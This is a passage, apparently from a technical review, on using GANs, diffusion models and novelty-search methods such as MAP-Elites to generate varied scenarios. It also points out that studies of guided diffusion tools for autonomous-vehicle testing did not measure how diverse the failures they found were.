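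The case for GANs on small datasets is less certain. They have produced usable results from 77 kitchen layouts and from single maps, but those studies did not compare them with a small diffusion model trained on the same examples. Where a large pretrained model already covers the subject, as with street photographs, a few examples may be enough to fine-tune it, which would remove the GAN's advantage.

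Most methods for seeking novelty don't depend on a GAN. Novelty search and MAP-Elites need only something to alter and a way to measure the resulting behaviour, so they can alter a GAN's latent vector, a diffusion model's starting noise or a written prompt. Researchers have already applied the CAN's style ambiguity loss to diffusion models. An engineer could also use this loss as guidance, or add a term to J that rewards distance from earlier scenarios.

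The guided diffusion methods DiffScene and Safe-Sim reward danger and plausibility. Their developers measured collisions, realism and control, but not how much the failures differed from one another. An 87% collision rate could therefore come from many different mistakes by the tested car or from the same mistake repeated.
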